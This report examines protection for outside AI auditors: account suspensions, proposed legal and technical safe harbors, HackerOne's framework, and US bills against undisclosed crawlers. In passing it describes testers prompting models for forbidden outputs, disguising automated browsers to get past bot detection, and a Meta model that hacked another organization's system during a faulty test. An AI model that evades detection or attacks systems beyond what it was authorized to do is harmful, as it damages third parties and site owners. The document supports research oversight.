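If a model fails on 0.1% of requests, an attacker who loses the account after 50 requests has a 5% chance of success, compared with 86% for one who can send 2,000. But a tester needs those 2,000 requests too. After 50 requests without a failure, the tester can say only that the failure rate is probably below 6%, which is 60 times the true rate.

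### Documented suspensions

The best-known case involves the image generator Midjourney. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen showed that it would produce close copies of images from films. The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation, according to Longpre's team, which includes Southen. The team adds that suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Opening new accounts is difficult because companies also ban credit cards and email addresses.

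Longpre and colleagues write that Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten such research with suspension or legal action. The clause they quote targets users who knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and cost Midjourney money. It doesn't mention research, but it could cover a researcher who deliberately prompts for a film still.

The same paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection have also suspended accounts during public-interest research, but that Midjourney did so most often. It omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check or count these cases.

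The better-documented cases from 2026 involve people who were using a model as a tool rather than testing it. On 23 October OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j, which held about $500 in credit, for "cyber abuse". Two days earlier the researcher had published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account 11 days after closing it and apologized, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

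Other users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reported bans since 12 October, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans. Some researchers who check what data devices send to their manufacturers are now switching to models they can run on their own computers.

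OpenAI took 11 days to correct its mistake even though the researcher was well known and the case had attracted wide attention. A ten-week study that questions a chatbot every day would lose 16% of its data to an 11-day suspension. A safety tester might wait longer because, unlike the television researcher, they may not be able to say truthfully that they never asked for anything forbidden.

### The two safe harbors

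Longpre's team wants AI companies to make two voluntary promises to people who test their systems in good faith. A legal safe harbor would protect testers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts. Both would cover attempts to elicit any output that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. Most existing promises covered only traditional security flaws, such as those that give access to other people's accounts.

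The legal safe harbor has four parts. The company would make no claim under section 1201, the anti-circumvention rule that Google and Reddit have invoked against scrapers. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

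Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests. It would also run an access program with independent and timely review, hear appeals, and reinstate wrongly suspended researchers.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, and avoid disrupting them or harming other users. They would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposed someone's personal data, they would have to stop, report the exposure and delete their copies.

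These duties come from computer security, where the company can typically fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. They fit some AI audits badly. A newspaper that finds a chatbot giving the wrong polling date can't wait 90 days if the election is next week. A researcher can't measure how often a model reveals personal data if they have to stop after the first case. A usable policy would need exceptions for both.

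Longpre's team considers it essential that the company can't decide by itself who acted in good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time.

### Approval in advance or appeal afterwards

A company has to distinguish researchers from attackers, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do it. One is to let trusted universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys for the researchers it approved, and would be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. The company would no longer choose individual researchers, but it could still pick only friendly institutions.

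The alternative is to let the company suspend accounts as before, but give researchers a transparent way to appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. This leaves the company in control and helps researchers only after their work has stopped.

The paper's appendix combines the two. Researchers would register their plans, including the forbidden topics they meant to test. If the company's system flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations matched the plan, and whether there was any sign of broken disclosure rules. A company that still had doubts could suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher could then appeal, with a decision due in perhaps 30 days.

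Registration would greatly reduce the time needed to review appeals. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts a month, 100 of them belonging to researchers, and half of all suspended users claim to be doing research. At half an hour per claim, the company would spend 2,500 hours a month on reviews, almost all of it on false claims. If only people with a registered plan could claim protection, and 150 of the suspended users had one, it would spend 75 hours.

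But the check for a recognized institution could exclude journalists, small watchdog groups, and people like Southen, an artist who found the flaw alone or with one collaborator. The scheme would need a way to vouch for such outsiders, or it would mainly protect academics.

### Seven companies in early 2024

Longpre's team compared the policies of seven AI companies. The table shows the parts that matter most to a suspended researcher:

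| Company | Protection from legal action | Explains how it enforces its policy | Gives some reason for a block | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research, with unclear limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but allows adversarial tests if the tester reports harmful outputs | No | No | No |
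| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

An appeals process evidently isn't enough, since Midjourney had one and still accounted for the most suspensions the team knew of. The comparison covers the companies' written policies, not how they enforced them. OpenAI's enforcement, for example, was often lax, according to the same paper.

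Unlike most of the others, Meta let people download its Llama 2 model. A researcher running the model on their own computer has no account to lose, which is partly why so much safety research used Llama. However, the licence ended if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation. A downloaded model may also behave differently from a chatbot built on it, just as API answers differ from those on the public page.

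### How strong the evidence of deterrence is

The risk of losing an account gives researchers a reason to avoid some tests, but it is hard to say how many do. Longpre's team reports that researchers delay work, choose harmless topics over dangerous ones, and share sensitive findings only with close contacts. The team also reports a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get into the company's research programs.

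All of this comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The authors didn't conduct a survey and don't say how many people reported each problem. They admit that the sample is skewed because it contains only people who had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out anyone the rules had deterred entirely, so it could understate the deterrence. On the other hand, the authors were campaigning for a policy change, and people with complaints may have been more eager to talk to them.

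This shows that some experienced researchers worry about suspension, but it can't support an estimate of how much research has been lost, and nobody seems to have produced one since. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many suspended users said they were researchers and how many of those it reinstated.

### What companies and governments did with the proposal

In late January 2024, OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and responded by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The team got no reply when it emailed to ask how the usage policy applied to research.

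An open letter accompanied the paper in March 2024. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) helped write it and asked others to sign. In June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. The following February, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that few companies actively protected outside researchers.

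Researchers also sought an exemption from section 1201 through the US Copyright Office, which considers temporary exemptions every three years. A 2023 petition asked the office to let researchers bypass technical barriers to study bias in generative AI, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the office to cover AI safety as well. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the office refused in October 2024, by which time the request was for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems.

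Under the standard in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, petitioners for an exemption must show that section 1201 itself is more likely than not to harm lawful uses over the next three years. Suzanne Wilson, the office's general counsel, said in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* that the AI petition didn't meet this standard because an exemption wouldn't have cured the harms it described. She added that the office wasn't judging the research itself.

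That reasoning seems right about suspensions. A company that closes an account isn't relying on section 1201, and an exemption wouldn't make it reopen the account. The reasoning is less convincing for auditors who have to get past bot detection, but the SearchGuard lawsuits that made the legal risk concrete came a year later.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and the office has sorted them into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December, and opponents by 22 February 2027. Exemptions granted in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so an auditor whose work doesn't fit one of the ten classes will probably have to wait until 2030.

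### HackerOne's framework

The closest thing to an industry standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched on 20 January. HackerOne runs programs through which outsiders report security flaws to its customers. Any customer can adopt the safe harbor, and those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues.

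HackerOne's guidance also adopts Longpre's principle that the company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common best practice. The company also can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

HackerOne's framework is mostly a legal safe harbor. Its exemption from restrictive terms might help a suspended researcher argue their case, but the published commitments don't include keeping accounts open or a way to appeal a suspension. Customers also have to turn on the AI version, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs.

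HackerOne hasn't published a list of adopters. Its announcement names Anthropic as a customer, which doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted this promise. Companies that adopt it get a badge on their HackerOne page, so a researcher can check before starting a test.

As of January, the leading companies' policies were narrower. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Testers may do only the minimum needed to prove the vulnerability exists, and must coordinate with Anthropic on when to publish. A researcher who sends 5,000 prompts to measure political bias isn't looking for a reportable vulnerability, and so couldn't count on this policy for protection.

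### State laws

US states have started to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but haven't used these laws to protect researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviews ten bills in seven states, including laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review focuses on people who use a model to test other systems, such as a company's network, and finds no safe harbor for them in any of the bills.

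None of the bills makes researchers liable for anything either. Disclose.io is concerned that most of them give developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, because they require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. It labels this an inference. Most of the bills apply only to disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and ordinary security tests cause nothing close to that much harm. But a developer can't filter requests by how many people they will eventually hurt, so it filters them by the kind of skill they require.

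Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization, so a test that the network's owner has approved is not an attack. But the law doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse and closing the tester's account.

### The companies' reasons

Companies can't reliably tell from prompts whether a user is doing research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. If a company promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make the same claim. Being a researcher also doesn't prove that the work is safe. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic has cut off some researchers over possible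 bioweapons work.

Longpre's team replies that the protection would depend on what the researcher did, which a company or court can examine afterwards. An attacker would have broken the rules and so could not claim protection. This approach suits lawsuits better than account suspensions, because a company can always sue later, but an attacker whose account stays open during the review might get dangerous instructions before anyone decides that they weren't a researcher. Registering researchers in advance answers part of this objection. The company can also keep the model's refusals in place, since neither safe harbor requires removing them.

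Honest testers can cause damage too. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system over the internet, because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A promise by Meta not to sue its tester would not have helped the hacked organization. The proposal's ban on harming other systems would apply, but only after the harm had occurred.

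The law limits what a company can promise testers. A safe harbor can't protect them from criminal prosecution, as Longpre's team acknowledges, and asking an image generator for some kinds of illegal material can itself be a crime. A government can also restrict who may use a model. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that the US government had effectively barred everyone except US nationals from two of Anthropic's models. A company under such an order couldn't protect researchers who aren't US nationals, even if its policy included a safe harbor.

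Privacy is a reason to set rules for how testers handle data, but a weak reason to forbid testing. Testers have made models repeat personal information from their training data, and a company is right to insist that they don't keep or publish it. But banning the test leaves the information in the model, where someone less careful could find it.

### Selected evaluators

AI companies often prefer to choose their testers. OpenAI selects applicants for a network of outside red teamers and commissions them for particular jobs. CyberScoop reports that some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a program on safety and misuse.

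Selected evaluators can get access that no safe harbor provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify it by how much of the model evaluators can examine, how much the company tells them, and how long they have. They define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
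|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probability of each word ("grey-box") | Substantial | A large increase in capability |
| AL3 | Full internal access, including the ability to retrain the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

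Even AL1 can include pre-release testing of a model without refusals or safety filters, which an auditor with an ordinary account doesn't get. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards on the public product can hide a model's capabilities, and that usage limits can keep a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. A safe harbor would keep the auditor's account open but wouldn't remove either obstacle.

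Selected evaluators may still have little time. According to the same paper, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that companies can manage the risks of deeper access, such as leaks of trade secrets, with safeguards like those other industries already use for auditors.

In 2026 OpenAI also began to offer selected users more permissive models. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a program for vetted security professionals, who still have to obey the usage policies. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, after many had met high refusal rates across leading models. This access helps people who use a model to protect other systems, but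 it doesn't give anyone the right to investigate OpenAI's own products.

Vetted users can lose access too. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had removed them from the program. OpenAI blamed a technical error.

The two arrangements serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. Testing before release whether a model can help build a weapon requires deep access, which a company can safely give only to a few people it has vetted. An ordinary account is enough to test whether a chatbot copies artists' work or misinforms voters, but the tester must be free to ask questions the company would rather avoid. Midjourney, for example, would have had little reason to commission Southen's test.

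### What an AI company can't open

A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. HackerOne's version says so explicitly, covering only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. For many of the audits that bot-blocking affects, the barrier belongs to somebody else:

| Audit | Who can stop it | What a safe harbor from the AI company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot for forbidden material | The AI company | Protect the tester and the account |
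| Saving answers from a chatbot's web page by program | The AI company | Permit the automation, but not necessarily get it past bot detection |
| Saving Google's AI Overviews | Google, and perhaps the owners of quoted text | Rule out a lawsuit by Google, but not by the other owners |
| Testing a shopping agent on a retailer's site | The retailer | Nothing at the retailer's site |
| Checking which news articles a model could have learned from | Publishers and their CDNs | Nothing |

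Companies could fix the second case easily. The technical safe harbor that Longpre's team proposed protects accounts from penalties but doesn't mention CAPTCHAs or blocked network addresses. A company could also promise to let registered researchers' browsers through, and set a usage limit high enough for the study.

Google's promise would protect the auditor less than it appears to, because Reddit could still sue. A statement from Google that the auditor had acted in good faith might help in court, though.

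### What web collection would need in addition

A safe harbor for web collection would have to come from everyone who could block or sue the auditor. For a news article, that might include the publisher, a photo agency whose picture appears on the page, and the CDN that filters visitors. An auditor can't ask them all, so the safe harbor would require either a standard promise that a site owner could adopt with one setting, or a law.

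Websites would probably be slow to adopt a voluntary promise, because they gain much less from it than AI companies do. OpenAI may learn about a flaw in its model from the people it protects. A newspaper that admits an auditor pays for the extra traffic and helps someone examine OpenAI's product. The newspaper would benefit mainly indirectly, if the audit showed that a chatbot was misquoting it or using its articles without a licence.

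The promise would also have to cover bot detection, which X's new terms for researchers do not cover. A website or CDN would have to allow approved research crawlers and correct mistaken blocks within a few days.

Site owners would reasonably want auditors to accept duties that Longpre's proposal doesn't include. Its rules concern flaws in an AI system, while site owners worry about server load and copying. An auditor could agree to limit requests per minute, keep the collected pages secure, and not pass them to anyone for AI training. A museum with a small server might set a much lower request limit than Amazon.

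Existing US law gives university researchers part of this protection. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that they may bypass technical locks to build collections for text and data mining (computer analysis of large numbers of works), provided they obtained the copies lawfully and keep them secure. The Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing this exemption until 2030. The exemption doesn't cover journalists or watchdog groups without a university partner, and it's unclear whether someone who disguised a browser to load a page has obtained the copy lawfully.

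Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a broader measure for the EU, a mandatory copyright exception for research. Neither contracts nor technical locks could override it. The exception would allow partnerships with companies and let researchers share the datasets they had mined so that others could repeat the analysis. This would deal with most of the copyright risk for auditors in the EU. Publishers would probably object to the sharing because AI developers could download the same datasets, which is already their complaint about Common Crawl. Restricting access to other approved researchers would meet much of that objection and still let those researchers check the results.

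## Bills and standards that would make every bot identify itself

Site owners can admit or refuse a crawler by name only if it identifies itself, and many crawlers don't. In 2026, US legislators proposed two laws against undisclosed crawlers, which the bills call "stealth" crawlers or bots. Engineers are also working on a standard that would let a crawler prove who operates it. Auditors sometimes have good reasons not to identify themselves, so the laws and the standard could both put them at a disadvantage.

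### New York's bill

The New York legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026. The bill also needs Governor Kathy Hochul's approval, so the headline of Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* was premature.

It is unclear whether Governor Hochul has signed or vetoed the crawler bill. It was still awaiting her decision on 13 October, according to *Web Scraping Digest* (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, 2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen. NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) counted 388 bills awaiting her decision on 4 November. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that by 23 November she had signed 40 of the waiting bills and vetoed 21, but the crawler bill may not have been among them. She agreed to sign at least five of these bills in return for changes that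 legislators will pass next year. A similar deal could still add an exemption for research to the crawler bill, which would take effect 90 days after becoming law.

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a crawler as any software that accesses a website. Read literally, that includes an ordinary web browser. The bill defines an operator as any individual, partnership, association, firm or business entity, along with its affiliates and owners. This definition covers a doctoral student, and Martinez and colleagues note that it doesn't expressly exempt nonprofits.

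The bill protects only "covered news sources". To qualify, a source must inform the public in the way newspapers and broadcasters do, and spend substantial labor and money on original content. It must also publish at least monthly, have a process for correcting errors, and reach at least 1,000 people a month in New York. It doesn't have to be based in the state, so the Guardian would almost certainly qualify. A misinformation site that never corrects its errors wouldn't qualify, so auditors would face less legal risk crawling it anonymously than crawling a reputable newspaper that way.

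A crawler has to disclose its identity and purpose by the time it visits. Its user agent must name the software, the version and the company behind it. The operator must also disclose every use that "could be" made of the content, in a format the publisher can access. Martinez and colleagues doubt that all this would fit in a user agent, but only the identity has to go there. The list of uses is a bigger problem, because neither an archive nor a researcher who plans to publish a dataset can foresee everything that others could do with the content.

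Failing to disclose violates the bill only if the operator also uses the crawler in a way that "would damage, impair or burden" the news source's operation or cause it economic harm. EFF leaves out this condition when it describes the bill as making undisclosed crawling of news sites illegal.

The condition may not protect auditors much, though, because the bill sets no minimum burden. Fetching 500 pages in a day would hardly slow a newspaper's site, but every request uses some of the server's capacity. "Economic harm" is vague too. If an audit revealed that a newspaper was publishing AI-written articles under invented names, the newspaper might lose subscribers. A court would probably blame that loss on the published findings rather than the crawling, as the judge did when X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but the bill's wording would let the newspaper argue otherwise.

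Only the state's attorney general, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, can sue for violations. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't specify what counts as a single violation. A study that visited one newspaper every day for ten weeks could face up to $1.05 million in penalties. If it visited 100 newspapers and each counted separately, the maximum would be $105 million. No attorney general is likely to demand that much from a university, but the possibility might worry the university's lawyers.

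Publishers couldn't sue under the bill, but they could use it to find out who ran a crawler. They would ask a court clerk to sign a subpoena ordering a service provider, such as an internet company, to identify an "alleged violator". New York normally requires a court order for disclosure before a lawsuit, but under the bill the clerk would have to sign within a reasonable time, and the bill doesn't require the publisher to present any evidence.

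Martinez and colleagues note that the bill also doesn't restrict what the publisher does with the name. A newspaper could send the auditor a legal threat or bring its own claim under section 1201, the anti-circumvention rule.

### The federal bill

The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would cover every website, platform and online service, not just news. Three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

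It contains two prohibitions. The first, which resembles New York's, bars anyone from using an undisclosed bot in a way that is "reasonably likely" to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. The second forbids intentionally passing a bot off as a person "in connection with a generative AI model or service", even if the bot does no harm.

The sponsors presumably had in mind companies that scrape pages for their AI products, but the second prohibition could also apply to people who audit those products. An auditor who disguises an automated browser as ordinary Chrome to record ChatGPT's answers is arguably using a disguised bot in connection with a generative AI service. A court could avoid this result by reading the phrase to cover only bots that collect material for a model. That reading would give less protection to people testing AI agents, because in those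 tests a generative model operates the browser. The maximum penalty is $53,000 per violation, so a tester whose disguised agent attempts 300 benchmark tasks could in theory face $15.9 million in penalties. Running headless Firefox with its default settings might not count as intentional disguise, even though the browser looks like ordinary Firefox.

State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could sue violators. The bill doesn't authorize the FTC to issue regulations, so the agency couldn't use it to define "burden" or exempt researchers.

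| | New York | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Sites protected | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | All websites and online services |
| Undisclosed crawler | Illegal if it would burden the site or cause economic harm | Illegal if it is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden the site |
| Bot posing as a person | No separate rule | Illegal in connection with generative AI, even without harm |
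| Who can sue | State attorney general | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day per violation | $53,000 per violation |
| Subpoena power for publishers | Yes | No |
| Exemption for research, journalism or nonprofits | None | None |

The FTC's usual authority mostly excludes nonprofits, and a court might apply the same limit to this bill. State attorneys general could still sue a university or a charity.

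### Why publishers want the bills

Publishers argue that they need to know who a bot belongs to before they can decide how to treat it. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*, run by the News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade group, presents disclosure as a first step toward a market for news content. A newspaper can refuse GPTBot or sell OpenAI a licence because GPTBot identifies itself, whereas a scraper that poses as a human reader gets the articles without permission.

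Bots also cost publishers money. The News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation* reports that local newspapers and broadcasters receive millions of bot visits a day. Supporters of the New York bill claim that more than half of the traffic at some news sites isn't human, according to the newspaper company CNHI. They have an interest in the bill, but their figure is close to Cloudflare's for its whole network. TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* adds that bot visits can make traffic figures less valuable for selling advertising.

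More than 300 media representatives went to Washington in September to lobby for the federal bill, according to *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026). The Office of Rep. Gus Bilirakis lists the New York Times, News Corp and Reddit among the companies that support the bill (*Bilirakis, Lee, and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*).

Bailey and Vartanian, one of whom works at the Internet Archive, reply that knowing a crawler's name doesn't reduce the number of requests it sends. A company that identifies itself and then makes 10,000 requests a minute would comply with New York's bill. But a publisher that knows the company's name can block it or send it an invoice. Publishers can also limit how many requests they accept from each network address, but scrapers can get around these limits by spreading their requests over thousands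 of addresses.

EFF similarly argues that the problem is aggressive crawling rather than anonymity. This argument works well for server load but poorly for advertising, because a bot that poses as a reader distorts a newspaper's audience figures even if it doesn't crawl aggressively. Disclosure would fix that distortion directly.

The scrapers that cause the most trouble might not comply with a disclosure law. They already disguise themselves, and some operate from countries where a New York subpoena is hard to enforce. If they ignored the law while universities obeyed it, publishers would mostly learn the names of visitors who weren't causing the problem.

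### Objections to the bills

Eighteen civil society organizations asked Governor Hochul to veto the New York bill. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) quotes their letter as saying that the bill would end anonymity for automated access to the web and criminalize it. "Criminalize" is wrong, since the bill has only civil penalties. The letter's objection to the subpoenas is stronger, because publishers could get them without showing misconduct or injury.

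The Internet Archive (2026), which also asked for a veto, fears that websites would use the disclosed names to block or retaliate against archivists, journalists and researchers. EFF mentions a similar case, in which Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who were studying misinformation with automated tools. The Archive also objects that a law for news sites would not help Wikipedia or libraries, which suffer from the same crawlers. The federal bill would cover both.

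NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the New York bill shortly before it passed. It argued that the bill's broad definitions would cover search indexing and security scans, and that operators could be liable without knowing they had broken the law. NetChoice's members have a commercial interest in crawling cheaply, but ZwillGen's lawyers made much the same complaint about missing definitions.

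Several of the critics' examples don't fit the New York bill. EFF cites investigations of Amazon by the news organizations The Markup and ProPublica, both of which used software that posed as an ordinary shopper. Bailey and Vartanian say the state bill would prohibit The Markup's work, but the bill wouldn't apply because Amazon's shop isn't a news source. It also wouldn't cover another of their examples, a Wall Street Journal investigation that analyzed over 31,000 financial disclosures by government employees, unless the reporters took the documents from news sites. The federal bill could cover all three investigations if the crawling was likely to burden the sites.

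Bailey and Vartanian also argue that a duty to identify oneself before reading a public website burdens the constitutional freedom to receive information. They compare it to the law the Supreme Court struck down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which made people identify themselves to the government before they could receive certain political mail. The comparison has some force, but the bills require disclosure to a website rather than to the government, and mostly penalize a failure to disclose only when the crawling also does harm. No court has ruled on either bill.

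### How a crawler can prove its identity

Both bills require an accurate user agent, but a scraper can easily fake one. The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing a way to identify bots by cryptography instead. It uses digital signatures:

1. The crawler's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own web domain.
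2. For each request, the crawler signs a short text with the private key. The text includes the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires. The request carries the signature and says where to find the public key.
3. The site, or the CDN in front of it, fetches the public key and uses it to check that the signature matches the text and is still valid.

Only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes this check. Because the signed text names the site, someone who intercepts a signature can't use it to impersonate the crawler on another site.

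A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever controls the key on that domain. It doesn't show whether the operator is a university or a scraping company, what they will do with the page, or how many more pages they will request. The site still has to decide whether to let the crawler in, and it could refuse or charge every signed crawler except Google's.

EFF supports the group's aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them, but worries that sites will restrict crawling to a list of approved, signed bots and make everyone else pay. It also criticizes another IETF group, AI Preferences, which is working on ways for publishers to use robots.txt to object to AI uses of their content, because such objections could become legally binding in some countries.

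Cloudflare's verified bots are already a list of this kind, since its bot protection blocks other bots by default. Cloudflare requires honesty and good conduct from the operators of verified bots. A signature would help an operator meet the first requirement. But a researcher would find it harder to show good conduct before a two-week crawl has begun than a search engine whose crawler has visited Cloudflare's customers every day for years. Cloudflare also has no category for research, so a researcher would have to apply under a different one.

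A university could avoid part of this by running one permanent, signed crawler for all its researchers. The crawler would build a track record, and the university could cut off anyone who misused it. The operator of every site it visited would also know that the visit came from the university.

### The argument for anonymous auditing

That knowledge can spoil an audit. The argument for anonymity has four premises:

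1. If a crawler discloses its operator and purpose, the site can tell that somebody is auditing it.
2. The site can show the auditor something different from what it shows ordinary users.
3. Some sites have a reason to do so.
4. The auditor can't tell from identified visits alone whether this has happened.

If all four are true, an audit that uses only identified visits can't establish what ordinary users see.

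The bills require crawlers to state their purpose, so the first premise is true of any crawler that obeys them. The second is easy to confirm, since Seiden's team and Reddit have each shown particular crawlers content that other visitors didn't get.

Motive varies much more from site to site. Uber had a motive when cities were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. In 2017 the New York Times reported that the company had identified the officials doing this and shown them a version of its app with fake cars. Most sites probably would not go to that trouble for a student's crawler. Bailey and Vartanian write that a site's behavior "will change" if it knows who is observing it, which is too strong as a general claim. Because of the fourth premise, the argument requires only a realistic chance that the behavior will change.

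The fourth premise holds unless the auditor has something to compare the identified visits with. Anonymous visits by a program would provide that comparison, but the bills restrict them. Volunteers could instead open the same pages by hand, which would take much more time.

All four premises are likely to hold when discrimination is hidden. Suppose a rental site uses an AI system to screen inquiries, and an auditor sends it pairs of inquiries that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. For ordinary users, the system answers one applicant and ignores the other in 8% of pairs. If the site recognizes the auditor and switches the screening off, she will find no difference in 1,000 pairs. By the usual statistical rule, she would conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%. Collecting more data would only make her more confident in the wrong answer, since with 10,000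 pairs the limit would fall to 0.03%.

The rental site has a fair objection to this study, because its staff might spend time on applicants who don't exist. That wasted time could also count as a burden under the federal bill. New York's bill wouldn't apply, since the site doesn't publish news.

Routine archiving is very different because a newspaper has little reason to write a special version of an article for an archive. The saved copy is normally accurate even if the crawler identifies itself, as the Internet Archive's crawlers already do. Disclosure reduces the Archive's coverage, since hundreds of news sites block it by name. That is a serious loss, but the Archive can see which pages it is missing, whereas the auditor in the rental example has a complete dataset and no sign that anything is wrong with it.

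Most AI audits fall between these two cases. A researcher who studies training data can usually identify the crawler without affecting what the pages say, although more sites may refuse it. In the Bamberg test, the "HeadlessChrome" label alone reduced the number of working sites by about 8%. Someone who tests a chatbot has a stronger reason to stay anonymous, because the company that would benefit from a good result owns both the chatbot and the web page. In an agent test, the auditor has little reason to hide from the retailer, whose site isn't being tested, but the agent's developer shouldn't know which orders are part of the test.

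### Designs between anonymity and disclosure

Auditors could disclose their identity to somebody other than the site, or disclose it later. Neither idea seems to have a prominent backer in the debate over the two bills. The closest proposal comes from Longpre's team, which suggested that AI companies let universities vouch for their researchers and answer for any misuse. It was meant to protect researchers' accounts, but a similar arrangement could work for crawlers.

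A library consortium, for example, could check each researcher's plan and sign the crawler's requests with the consortium's own key, keeping a private record of who made each request. A site with a problem could complain to the consortium, which would stop the crawler and, in serious cases, name the researcher. This would protect auditors from retaliation while giving sites someone to hold responsible. However, the site would still know that the visitor was a researcher, so it could switch off the discriminatory screening and distort the audit's result.

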